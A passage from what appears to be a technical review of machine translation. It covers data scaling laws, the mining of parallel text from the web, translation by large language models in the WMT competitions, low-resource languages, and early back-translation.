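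The prediction that filling the gaps in the phrase tables would greatly improve translation is harder to check, because neural systems have no phrase tables. Google's old system offers indirect evidence. Its parallel text for each language pair was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public collections, so its tables must have been far more complete than the Bristol tables. Human raters still scored its translations well below those of human translators, and a neural network removed most of that difference. But Zipf's law means that even Google's tables lacked most long phrases, so this evidence does not refute the prediction.

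Linguistic rules never became the remedy that Turchi and colleagues had hoped for. Google's statistical system remained a phrase-based lookup table to the end, according to Saphra and colleagues, and research on syntax and semantics left no lasting inventions in the field. Splitting words into pieces achieves some of what such rules were meant to, because it lets a system apply what it has learned from one form of a Spanish verb to another. However, neural systems still make more mistakes on adjectives and verbs than on nouns. Turchi and colleagues also suggested generating artificial training data, which proved much more useful in the form of back-translation.

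### Where the argument went wrong

Turchi and colleagues had blamed missing phrases rather than their system's design because the system translated sentences from its training text much better than new ones.

The same reasoning gives an absurd result for a program that stores whole sentences with their translations. The program would match the reference translations exactly on its own training text and score close to zero on new sentences, so by the Bristol argument its design is perfect and it lacks only data. It actually fails on new sentences because its design doesn't let it use any part of a stored sentence to translate a different one. A phrase table does much better because it can reuse parts of sentences, but unlike a neural network, it can't use what it has learned about one phrase to translate a similar one.

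The Bristol experiment indicated that phrase tables lost a lot of quality from having too little text. But the size of that loss also depends on the system's design, and the experiment tested only one design, so it could not show that another would lose as much with the same text.

The number of parameters in a neural translation network was a poor guide to how much data it needed, because every sentence adjusts parameters that many other words and sentences also use. Turchi and colleagues had reasonably begun from the standard view that a richer class of models can come closer to the truth, but that finding the right model in that class takes more data. Sutskever and colleagues' network had 384 million parameters, more than the number of French words in its training text, so by a simple parameter count it should have been severely short of data. Koehn and Knowles's results for small collections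 seemed to confirm this, until Sennrich and Zhang changed the settings.

Turchi and colleagues had allowed for this in a caveat about radically different representations of language, a description that fits neural networks well. But the caveat was one sentence near the end of the paper, and they wrote in the abstract that larger datasets or new statistical methods were unlikely to bring significant improvements. The caveat also included no way to estimate how much a new representation might help.

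Even a neural system might not have done much better on their own data at first. At typical sentence lengths, the Bristol corpus held roughly 30 million words in each language, not far above the size at which Koehn and Knowles's network overtook the phrase-based system. A network trained on it with 2017 settings might have been only a point or so ahead. Better settings would probably have widened the lead to several points, since Sennrich and Zhang's network was more than six points ahead on a tenth as much text.

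## Scaling laws fitted to neural translation

Sennrich and Zhang had shifted a network's learning curve substantially only by changing its settings. Other researchers looked for a property of the curve that stays the same when the system changes. They trained neural translators on larger and larger samples of parallel text and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results.

### A power law and a straight line

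The usual formula is

L(D) = L∞ + A × D^(−α)

where D is the amount of training text and L(D) is the loss. The loss is normally the network's cross-entropy on new reference translations, or how badly it predicts their tokens from the source sentences. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited text. A sets the size of the part that more text can remove, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks. Kolachina and colleagues had used the same curve upside down for phrase-based systems, with a ceiling on BLEU in place of the floor.

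The constant gain per doubling that Turchi and colleagues found has no such limit. Under a power law, each doubling brings 2^(−α) times the gain of the one before. If α is 0.13, that is 91%, and after five doublings the next one still brings 64% as much as the first. If the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.10, the total fall is:

| Doublings | Constant gain | Power law, α = 0.13 | Power law, α = 0.28 |
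|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 1.16 | 0.57 |

A straight line drawn from the start of the α = 0.13 curve to its value after five doublings stays within about 0.02 of the curve between those points. Extended to 20 doublings, the line predicts a fall of 1.68, while the curve predicts 0.97. On a BLEU curve that starts at one point per doubling, the same bend would be about 0.2 points, well within the noise from tuning. A few doublings of data are therefore not enough to distinguish the line from the curve, even though their long-range forecasts differ greatly.

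### The fitted exponents

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained German–English translation networks on samples of a corpus of 4.5 million sentence pairs, each about twice as large as the last. They measured the share of tokens that the network got wrong, rather than cross-entropy. For two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, the error followed a power law with a floor, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 respectively.

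Someone training on more text would normally use a larger network too, so Hestness and colleagues also searched for the best network size for each sample. The best results fitted a power law without a floor, with an exponent of about 0.13. At that rate, halving the error takes more than 200 times as much text. This exponent is a projection, because the networks trained on the largest samples were already doing worse than the trend. Hestness and colleagues thought that a more thorough search for settings would bring those networks closer to the trend.

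The exponents for one corpus and one type of network thus ranged from 0.13 to 0.36, depending on whether the network could grow and whether the formula had a floor. Exponents from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. The shape of a curve is also open to interpretation. Banko and Brill had plotted their results as nearly straight lines, but Hestness and colleagues thought the same results looked like a power law.

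Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers, a newer type of network built mainly from attention, to translate Russian, German and Chinese into English. The networks had up to 56 million parameters and were trained on between 40,000 and 51 million sentence pairs. The formula fitted to cross-entropy had no floor, and the exponents for data were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.43. Refitting the formula with only 3 to 6% of the text changed the exponents by less than 0.03. The exponent was therefore stable over four or five doublings of the data, for one type of network and one source of text.

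The power law broke down below about 40,000 pairs, where the loss stopped rising at 7.8. A model that ignored the source sentence and guessed English words by their frequency would have had a loss of about 7. Gordon and colleagues cut the vocabulary from 30,000 word pieces to 2,000, and the power law held again. Sennrich and Zhang had needed the same change to get a network to work on small collections.

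At Google, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, went up to 512 million English–German pairs, starting from 500,000. They fitted the formula

L(D) = A × (1/D + C)^p

where D is in millions of pairs and C is smaller for larger networks. While 1/D is much larger than C, this is nearly the plain power law A × D^(−p). As D grows, 1/D becomes negligible and the loss levels off at A × C^p. The exponent p was about 0.28.

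For one network of 300 million parameters, C was 0.057, so 1/D and C are equal at about 18 million pairs. By the fitted formula, increasing the data from 18 million to 512 million pairs lowers this network's loss from 1.06 to 0.88, and unlimited text would lower it only to 0.87. To gain more from the text, a builder would need a larger network.

### Changes of architecture and noise

If a change to a system alters only A, the worse version needs a fixed multiple of the text to match the better one, whatever the level of quality. If the exponent changes, the multiple keeps growing as quality rises. Bansal and colleagues therefore measured 20 learning curves with different networks and different kinds of training text. They fitted one exponent to each group of curves and found that it described the whole group well. The last column of the table is calculated from their values:

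| Training set-up | p | A | C | Floor, A × C^p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.285 | 1.97 | 0.057 | 0.87 |
| Transformer with an older, recurrent network writing the output | 0.285 | 2.01 | 0.078 | 0.97 |
| Clean text | 0.296 | 1.97 | 0.064 | 0.87 |
| Noise in the source sentences | 0.296 | 2.22 | 0.067 | 1.00 |
| Noise in the translations | 0.296 | 2.77 | 0.323 | 1.98 |
| Web text, lightly cleaned | 0.278 | 2.50 | 0.034 | 0.98 |
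| Web text, strictly filtered | 0.278 | 2.13 | 0.064 | 0.99 |

When text is scarce, the recurrent version needs only about 8% more of it to match the full transformer. Bansal and colleagues concluded that more data can make up for a slightly worse architecture, but by their own figures this holds only until the transformer has about 37 million sentence pairs. Beyond that, the transformer's loss is lower than the recurrent version can reach with any amount of text.

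The noise consisted of random characters, deleted words and mismatched sentences. When the noise was in the translations, the network would still have had a loss of 1.98 even with unlimited text, about the same as it reached on one million clean pairs.

Filtering web text left the loss floor almost unchanged. When the amount of text is the limit, a model needs about 1.8 times as many lightly cleaned pairs as filtered pairs to reach the same loss. But the filter discarded 60% of the pairs, so the remaining 40% were worth about as much as 70% of the full collection. A builder with a fixed amount of web text and enough computing power would therefore get a lower loss by training on all the text.

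This seems to contradict Khayrallah and Koehn, whose neural system lost 9.9 BLEU points when they added raw web text. Light cleaning probably explains the difference. Bansal and colleagues had checked the language of each sentence, which would have removed most of the untranslated copies that did so much damage in the earlier experiment.

Only one change clearly moved the exponent. When the source sentences came from back-translation, it fell to just under 0.2.

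Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added noise to the formula itself. They trained English–German networks on 500,000, one million and two million pairs, after blanking out half the tokens in up to half of the pairs. Their formula is

L = E + B / (D^β × Q^γ)

where E is the floor and Q is the share of undamaged pairs. They estimated β at 0.25 to 0.26 and γ at 0.17 to 0.19. By these values, damaging half the pairs did about as much harm as removing 38% of the text, so the damaged pairs were still worth a little. The estimate of β is close to Bansal's exponent, but it comes from only two doublings.

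### Loss and translation quality

All these exponents describe loss, and users see only the translations. Gordon and colleagues found that BLEU rose exponentially as the loss fell:

BLEU ≈ C × e^(−kL)

Here C and k are constants that depend on the language pair and the vocabulary. The relation was fairly reliable above 15 BLEU and noisy below. Combining it with their power law gives

BLEU = C × exp(−K × D^(−α))

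where K is another constant. With the amount of text on a logarithmic axis, this curve is S-shaped and steepest where BLEU is 37% of C. If α is 0.35, the gain per doubling stays within about a quarter of its maximum for nearly six doublings. A power law in the loss can therefore produce a BLEU curve that looks straight over a range longer than the Bristol group's.

Gordon and colleagues used the combined formula to estimate the cost of improving translation into English from Tagalog and Swahili, each of which had fewer than 50,000 sentence pairs. They projected that spending about $60,000 on human translations would roughly double the data for either language and add 10 to 15 BLEU points. They warned that the relation between loss and BLEU was noisy at this scale, so the projection is a rough guide at best.

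*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2021) varied the size of the network but kept the training text fixed at about 2.2 billion English–German sentence pairs, so its exponents measure the returns to larger networks, not to more text. It fitted separate exponents for the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and the decoder, which produces the translation. Enlarging the decoder lowered the loss more.

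The benefit of a larger network depended on which side of each test pair was the original text and which was a translator's version of it. For English-to-German translation, a source-original test uses text written in English, with German translations as the references. A target-original test uses text written in German, and the network has to recover that German from a translator's English version.

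On target-original tests, larger networks had lower loss and higher BLEU. On source-original tests the loss also fell, but beyond a certain size BLEU got worse. BLEURT, a score computed by a neural network, followed the same pattern.

Translated text is usually simpler and less varied than original writing, so a moderately large network can predict it about as well as possible. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated that a network 2.5 times the size of their baseline would come within 0.05 of the floor on every source-original test, while the target-original tests would require one 11 times the baseline's size. This explains why the loss stops improving much, but not why BLEU falls. The larger networks may have produced worse translations, or good translations that were less like the references. BLEURT can't show which happened, since it also compares the output with the references.

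The source-original test is closer to how people use a translation program, because they usually give it text originally written in the source language. Bansal and colleagues varied the amount of text instead of the size of the network, and found no systematic difference between the two kinds of test in how fast the loss fell.

Loss and translation quality can also respond differently to more text. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) trained a three-billion-parameter network on ordinary web text (pretraining), then on parallel text. When the web text was half English and half the other language of the translation task, more pretraining lowered the loss and raised BLEU. The loss followed a power law, while BLEU followed a formula based on the logarithm of the amount of text.

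The results were different for English–French translation when the web text contained no French. With 42 million or 210 million tokens of parallel text, pretraining on more English kept lowering the loss, but BLEU rose at first and then fluctuated or fell. Pretraining only on German or only on Romanian had a similar effect. Anyone who looked only at the loss would have kept adding text after it stopped improving BLEU. In English–German translation, BLEU kept rising even with pretraining only on French or only on Romanian. Isik and colleagues did not find out why the two language pairs differed.

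Pretraining also helped less when there was more parallel text. With the full 21 billion tokens for English–French, it brought little or no improvement, even when half the web text was French.

Researchers have not agreed on a formula relating loss to BLEU. Gordon and colleagues fitted an exponential, Ghorbani and colleagues fitted a power law on target-original tests, and Bansal and colleagues found a nearly straight line. *OWLS* (2025), a study of speech recognition and speech translation, fitted a power law directly to BLEU. Over the range of one experiment these curves can look similar, as the two forms for data do, so forecasting BLEU from loss adds a second uncertain extrapolation to that of the loss itself.

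### Larger models and new methods

Scaling laws can fail even within one family of networks. In *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024), Caillaut, Qader and colleagues trained six translation models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using the same kind of network as chatbots. A scaling law described the models' loss, but it did not predict the loss well for much larger models or for a different mix of text.

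The most recent large experiment used models already trained on a great deal of text. In *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026) continued training Google's open Gemma 3 models on 46 languages, with between 100 million and 3 billion tokens per language. They used parallel text first and added monolingual text where the parallel text ran out. Translation improved with every increase in data, but by less each time, especially in the larger models. They did not fit a formula to these results.

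After the full training, which ended with a small set of high-quality translations, scores for translation out of English rose as follows on a variant of BLEU:

| Parameters | Original model | After translation training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 19.9 | 35.1 | 15.2 |
| 4 billion | 31.9 | 39.6 | 7.7 |
| 12 billion | 38.3 | 41.2 | 3.0 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the original models had eight sample translations in their prompts. Still, the largest model gained least from the same text, probably because it had already learned more of what could be learned from it. The flattening was clearest on COMET, a score from a neural network trained to predict human ratings. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 90.2, against 90.4 for the best commercial system, so part of the flattening may occur because COMET scores can't go much higher.

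None of these fits can predict how well a new method would perform. Kolachina's ceiling applied to Moses, a phrase-based system, and even an accurate curve for Moses could not have shown how well neural translation would do. The floor in a neural scaling law is also specific to the system, since in Bansal's formula it falls as the network grows. Bansal and colleagues said they did not know whether their exponent would hold for very different architectures.

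Hestness and colleagues had likewise found nothing that improved the exponent, although for translation they had tested only one architecture. They projected an exponent of 0.13, whereas theoretical work had predicted 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the error would take four times as much text instead of more than 200 times as much.

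## The 2010 claim that usable translated text was running out

A learning curve can predict the effect of doubling the text, but the prediction is useful only if someone can find that much text. In December 2010 Andreas Zollmann, who had worked at Google Translate for a year, said that there was little more to find. Google had crawled most of the public web and was scanning millions of books, so its researchers were better placed than most to know.

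### What Zollmann and Och said

Zollmann told *The Observer*, a British newspaper, that each doubling of the translated data had improved the output by about 0.5% (Adams, 2010, *Finally, you are speaking my language*). But he said "there isn't that much more data in the world that we can use", so it was "much more important again" to add other approaches and rule-based models.

According to Adams, Phil Blunsom of Oxford also doubted that adding data would keep improving translation, but he described a different difficulty. A program has to search through possible sentence structures, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, and more text doesn't shorten that search.

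Och, who led Zollmann's team, had sounded much more optimistic nine months earlier. "The current quality improvement curve is still pretty steep," he told the *New York Times* (Helft 2010).

Both statements can be true. Och was talking about how fast the service was improving, and Zollmann about what more translated text would add. A service can improve quickly because of better methods or faster computers. Och also told Helft that models get better the more text they process, but he was discussing Google's English language model, and nobody was suggesting that monolingual text had run out.

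The answer may also have depended on the language. Google Translate handled 52 languages in March 2010 and 58 by early 2011, when Och said in an interview for Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* that Google needed human translations to build a system for a language, but that its algorithms now needed fewer of them. He mentioned Yiddish, Icelandic and Haitian Creole. Doubling the text again would probably have helped a good deal for Icelandic, even if it would have helped little for French.

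Zollmann's 0.5% is harder to interpret. In 2005 Och had put the gain from doubling the monolingual text at 0.5 BLEU points and the gain from doubling the parallel text at 2.5. Zollmann gave the smaller number but attached it to translated text. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Zollmann or the newspaper mixed up the two kinds of text.
- The gain from parallel text really had fallen to about 0.5 by 2010. This is plausible, since Koehn and Knowles's phrase-based system gained only 0.9 points per doubling at its largest sizes, and Google had much more text than that, a lot of it from the wrong domain.
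- The two men were using different units. Researchers often call a BLEU point a percent, but an improvement of 0.5% in a score of 40 would be only 0.2 points.

It's unclear from the interview which rate was right. If Google had missed three more doublings of translated text, it would have lost 7.5 points at Och's rate and 1.5 at Zollmann's. So if Zollmann's figure was right, running out of translated text was a small loss. It was still a good reason to look for other methods.

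### Finding translations on the web

Google could most easily get translated text from official bodies. The United Nations translates its proceedings into six languages, and the European Parliament translated its own into 23, but this text grows only as fast as the institutions produce it. Most of the remaining translations were on web pages and in books, where nobody had labelled them as translations, and searching for them is called mining.

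One early method of finding translated text starts with web addresses. If two addresses differ only in that one contains "/en/" and the other "/fr/", the pages may be translations of each other. The program checks whether their headings, paragraphs and links come in the same order, then matches up sentences within corresponding blocks, partly by length. Smith, Saint-Amand and colleagues used this approach in *Dirt Cheap Web-Scale Parallel Text from the Common Crawl* (2013). Searching 32 terabytes of a public web crawl took them less than a day and cost about $500 in rented computing, so a university group could now afford work that had recently taken a company like Google. The text they found improved news translation in all five language pairs they tested.

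Web addresses don't help match books, or translations on unrelated websites. *Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation* (2010), by Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues at Google, describes a method that uses only the documents' text. The program first translates every document into English with a fast, crude system. It then looks for documents from different languages whose English versions share rare word sequences, compares those candidates more closely, and aligns the sentences of the best matches. The translations can be full of mistakes because a few shared rare sequences are enough to connect two long documents.

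They ran this on more than two billion web pages and a large collection of scanned books. The work appeared in the same year as Zollmann's interview, so when he said there was little more text to use, his team had probably already done the most thorough search anyone had tried.

Later methods dropped the documents and compared individual sentences. A neural network turns each sentence into a vector, in such a way that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors whatever their language. The program then looks for close pairs. Closeness alone is a poor guide, because a sentence like "Thank you very much" is close to hundreds of sentences in any other language. Artetxe and Schwenk therefore proposed dividing by how close each sentence is to its neighbours in general:

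margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [½ × (A(x) + A(y))]

Here cos(x, y) measures how close the two vectors are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction, and A(x) is the average closeness of x to its nearest neighbours in the other language. Two invented cases show the effect:

| Sentence | cos(x, y) | A(x) | A(y) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you very much | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
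| The ferry to Bastia leaves at six | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

The second pair is less close but much more likely to be a real translation, because no other candidate is nearly as close. A builder keeps the pairs that score above a threshold slightly higher than 1.

### How much more there was

In *CCMatrix* (2021), Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues used this method to compare 71 billion sentences in 90 languages from web crawls, and found 10.8 billion pairs. Only 2.9 billion of the pairs included English, so a search for translations into and out of English would have missed most of them.

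Other open collections appeared around the same time. For 2025, the organisers of the field's annual competition recommended training text that included ParaCrawl, CCAligned and WikiMatrix, all of which come from mining. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers also supplied automatic quality scores for nearly all the sentence pairs, so entrants could throw out the bad ones.

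Google's own collection was even larger. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019), Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues trained a single network on 25 billion sentence pairs covering 103 languages. In 2021, Ghorbani and colleagues had about 2.2 billion pairs for English and German alone.

For anyone outside Google, then, the claim that little more text existed was wrong by a very large factor. The Bristol group had worked with 1.3 million sentence pairs. Raw web text contains many mismatches, so fewer pairs are usable than were mined, but filtering would not remove a difference of that size.

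Google did not publish how much translated text it had, so it is harder to judge whether the company had nearly run out. Adams credits it with "billions of sentences, trillions of words" of such text. Those figures would make the average sentence hundreds of words long, so the word count probably includes monolingual text. If the sentence count is right and Google had between two and six billion sentence pairs in 2010, its collection doubled two to four times to reach 25 billion by 2019. At Zollmann's rate, those doublings would have added one or two points to a phrase-based system, so he may have been roughly right about how much the system he was working on could gain from more text.

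The new text was also spread unevenly across languages. In Google's 2019 collection, the number of sentence pairs per language ranged from tens of thousands to nearly two billion.

### Translation by general language models

Zollmann assumed that a translation system learns to translate from parallel text. Large language models learn mostly from ordinary web text, yet they can translate, even though their builders did not at first set out to make translators. A user can ask for a translation directly or put a few sample translations in the prompt. Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2025) found in their survey, *Bridging the Linguistic Divide*, that going from one sample to five usually helps and that further samples add little.

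The first results were good but not the best available. In one comparison that Gain and colleagues summarise, ChatGPT, given no sample translations, scored about five BLEU points below commercial systems from Google, Tencent and DeepL. Its successor GPT-4 still scored below Google on BLEU, but people who didn't know which system was which preferred its translations.

An obvious explanation is that web text contains translations that nobody deliberately added to the training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster found more than 30 million translation pairs, in at least 44 languages, in the training text of PaLM, a Google language model. That is about 24 times as many pairs as the Bristol group had, even though PaLM was supposedly trained without parallel text. When they trained smaller models without the bilingual text, translation got substantially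 worse, but less so for the larger ones.

That left some ability to translate unexplained. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, suspected that it came from shorter scraps of translation, such as the name "Beijing News" with the Chinese name in brackets on an English newspaper's page. To find such scraps in Chinese web pages, their program picked out pieces of English, translated them with a commercial system, and compared the result with the surrounding Chinese. It sorted the matches into whole sentences with their translations, single words or names with theirs, and passages where the English and Chinese were only about related subjects.

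All three kinds together occurred in less than 5% of documents, and whole translated sentences were the rarest. In the Chinese pages, the program found about 2,500 documents with translated sentences and nearly two million with translated words.

Fu and colleagues then gave a small language model, with 560 million parameters, further training on each kind of text. For comparison, they trained it on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same web pages. These are the COMET scores when the prompt contained three sample translations:

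| Further training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 66.8 |
| Translated sentences | 61.6 | 69.3 |
| Random text, same amount | 54.9 | 61.8 |
| Translated words | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Random text, same amount | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| Related passages | 59.0 | 68.2 |
| Random text, same amount | 58.4 | 68.5 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that translated words matter about as much as translated sentences. However, there were over three times as many examples of translated words, and the lead over random text was still larger for sentences, at about seven points compared with three or four. An example with a translated sentence is probably more useful, but the web has many more examples with only translated words. In a model with 7.1 billion parameters, the leads were only two or three points from Chinese into English and almost vanished from English into Chinese,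 a direction the larger model could already translate fairly well.

Whether text is usable depends on the system learning from it. A phrase-based system could have made little use of a newspaper's name in brackets, so in 2010 the name was not "data that we can use".

If a model learns most of what it needs this way, a small amount of deliberate parallel text may be enough to teach it the rest. Xu, Kim and colleagues tested this in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023). They continued training Llama 2, an open model trained mostly on English, on monolingual text in six languages. They then trained it on about 58,000 carefully made sentence pairs, not many more than the 40,000 in IBM's first pilot. Across ten translation directions, BLEU rose by an average of more than 12 points over the original model. The gain also depended on the monolingual stage, which used billions of words.

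### General models in the annual competition

By 2024 general models were winning the field's annual competition, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, won in 9 of 11 language pairs. Most teams that entered had also built their systems on language models.

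In 2025 professional annotators marked the errors in each translation, and for most languages also gave it a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs and matched or beat the human translation in 10 of them. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts. They cautioned that the human translations, though professional, contained errors and were checked less than published translations would be.

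These victories are weaker evidence about parallel text than they seem. Google and Anthropic don't publish what their models train on, and both could have deliberately included a lot of parallel text. Llama 2 and PaLM are older and weaker, but more is known about their training.

For 2026 there are automatic scores from the technical report on a family of translation models, Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), *Hy-MT3*. Two language models compared each translation with a human one and scored it out of 100. The table gives results for translation between English and 32 other languages or so, for translation between English and 64 languages with less text, and for 20 language pairs from the 2026 competition:

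| System | Languages with more text | Languages with less text | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters | 94.8 | 92.7 | 85.6 |
| Hy-MT2, its predecessor | 92.1 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 |

The three general models, which reasoned before answering, did nearly as well on the 64 languages as on the others. Hy-MT2 did not cover those languages and did badly on them. Tencent added them for Hy-MT3, and the score rose by 25 points. So a developer who wants to cover these languages can evidently find enough text or manage with the text available.

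There are reasons to doubt the scores. The test sentences for the first two columns have been public since 2022, so the models may have trained on them. Tencent checked its scoring against human judgments only for eight directions from the competition and for Chinese and English, so most of the 64 languages remain unchecked. In the 2025 competition, a system built on an earlier Hunyuan model came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it considerably lower.

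### Languages that still have little text

The 2026 competition also included translation from English into Ligurian and Ladin, two small languages of northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Scandinavia. Tencent left those three out of its results. Even Tencent's 102 languages are a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000, and Zollmann's remark still holds for most of the rest.

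It is hard to measure how badly systems do on such languages. The 2025 competition included Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100, and Kocmi and colleagues called the translations "largely unusable". But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the annotators barely agreed with each other, so something was wrong with the references or the ratings. Better evidence that the systems did badly is that they often answered in Swahili, a much more widely spoken language of the same region. Systems can do well even when translated text is scarce. In Bhojpuri, another such language, spoken in northern India and Nepal, Gemini scored 94.9 and the human translation 92.6.

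Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tried to connect such failures with training text. They tested 15 systems, most of them open models smaller than the current leaders, on 22 language pairs. Since few developers publish how much text they used in each language, Qian and Scherrer measured how much of a model's vocabulary of word pieces a language uses:

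token activation rate = different pieces used in a sample of the language / all pieces in the vocabulary

Developers normally build a model's vocabulary by counting common sequences in a large body of text, so a language rare in that text gets few vocabulary pieces of its own. In one model, 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of 151,669 pieces, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates in nearly every model, and translation quality dropped for language pairs that included them. Across language pairs, the correlation between this rate and COMET scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 for all but one of the models measured.

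The rate is only a rough stand-in for the amount of training text because it also depends on the writing system, and Chinese uses thousands of characters while Hebrew uses fewer than thirty letters. The rate also doesn't fully explain translation scores. Chinese and French both had high rates, but translation between them scored lower than translation between French and Italian, probably because Chinese and French are so different. Pairs without English did worse in general, as one would expect if most parallel text has English on one side.

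Better mining will not necessarily help the smallest languages. *Climbing the Ladder (2026)* describes a Sicilian–English system whose parallel text came from the PDFs of *Arba Sicula*, a bilingual journal. The system's builders also tested whether a network that turns sentences into vectors could match sentences in Friulian, Ligurian, Lombard, Sardinian and Venetian with their English translations. The network chose the right translation 98.5 to 99.9% of the time. The test was easier than mining the web, because every sentence had a translation among about a thousand candidates. The matching still works, but these languages have no bilingual source like *Arba Sicula* to use it on.

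For languages in this position, some researchers have gone back to the rules that Zollmann thought would matter again. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a Northern Sámi–English entry built with Apertium, an open-source platform for rule-based translation. Its author made the language pair by combining existing dictionaries and translating existing rules. Another entry gave a language model explicit linguistic knowledge. Rules did not become important again for translation between the large languages, but a language can have a grammar and a dictionary even if hardly anyone has published a translation in it.

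## Back-translation and other training on a system's own output

Monolingual text is far more plentiful than parallel text, so from the mid-2000s researchers tried to turn it into parallel text by using a translation system to generate the missing side. The benefit isn't obvious, since a system's own translations seem to contain only what it has already learned.

### Phrase-based systems and their own translations

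Ueffing (2006), in *Using Monolingual Source-Language Data to Improve MT Performance*, used self-training to improve a Chinese–English system. The system translated its own test documents. Ueffing used a confidence score to pick the translations most likely to be right, usually about a quarter of them, and built a small extra phrase table from those. BLEU rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the three test sets, and by up to 1.1 on some kinds of text.

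Between 28% and 48% of the phrase pairs in the extra tables were new, but the system rarely used them. On newspaper editorials, it used 707 pairs from the extra table, and only 23 were new. Removing the new pairs left the gain about the same, so the benefit came from giving more weight to good phrases the system already had.

The system could improve its phrase table this way because its language model also helps choose among the stored phrases, and those choices end up in the output. The Chinese documents also showed which phrases mattered for this test. But as Ueffing pointed out, a system can't learn new words from self-training, or idioms when it knows only their separate parts.

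Schwenk (2008), in *Investigations on Large-Scale Lightly-Supervised Training for Statistical Machine Translation*, tried the same idea with up to 275 million words of French news. A small French–English system, trained on 2.4 million words of parallel text and dictionary entries, gained 1.0 point and did best with about 100 million words of machine translations. A larger system, trained on 116 million words, gained 0.6 points, although Schwenk called its best result a "fortunate peak".

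Schwenk also had the small system translate the French proceedings of the European Parliament, which already had human translations. Adding the machine translations raised BLEU by 0.7 points, about a third of the 2.2-point gain from adding the human ones.

### Translating backwards

A builder can also start with text in the language that the system translates into, and have a second system translate it backwards to supply the input side. Bertoldi and Federico (2009), in *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Machine Translation with Monolingual Resources*, compared the two directions. They had a Spanish–English system trained on United Nations documents and wanted it to translate European Parliament speeches:

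| Added speeches | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 |
| Spanish, machine-translated into English | 23.7 |
| English, in the language model only | 27.8 |
| English, also machine-translated into Spanish | 28.1 |
| Both languages, with human translations | 32.8 |

English speeches helped far more than Spanish ones, but nearly all of that came from the language model. Translating backwards added only 0.3 points.

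To separate the two effects, *Investigations on Translation Model Adaptation Using Monolingual Data* (Lambert, Schwenk and colleagues, 2011) used the same language model in all its systems. The best English–French system scored 29.3. Adding 45 million words of news translated backwards, from French into English, raised the score to 29.8, while adding the same amount translated forwards lowered it to 28.9.

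Lambert and colleagues attributed this to where the errors end up. When the backward system produces bad English, the phrase table gets an entry for a bad English phrase, which normal English input hardly ever matches. When the forward system produces bad French, the phrase table lists it as a translation of a normal English phrase. In the other direction, French to English, increasing the backward translations from 45 to 100 million words added at most 0.2 points.

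Back-translation can teach a phrase-based system new word forms if the backward system can ignore word endings. Bojar and Tamchyna (2011), in *Improving Translation Model by Monolingual Data*, give an example from Czech, where nouns change their endings. The parallel text contains "kočka" and "kočku" (cat) but not "kočce", the form that follows "o" (about). Their Czech–English system could ignore the last few letters of an unknown word, so it could translate "četl jsem o kočce" as "I read about a cat". From that pair, the English–Czech system learned to translate "about a cat" as "o kočce". Turchi and colleagues had suggested in 2008 that linguistic rules could generate artificial training data, and cutting off endings is about the simplest such rule.

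Bojar and Tamchyna tested eight language pairs with roughly 100,000 sentence pairs each. BLEU rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points over systems that already had the extra text in their language models. These figures may slightly overstate the gain, because they repeated the tuning for three language pairs whose first results had contradicted the others. In English–Czech translation, the gain became negligible at around two million sentence pairs.

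### Neural back-translation

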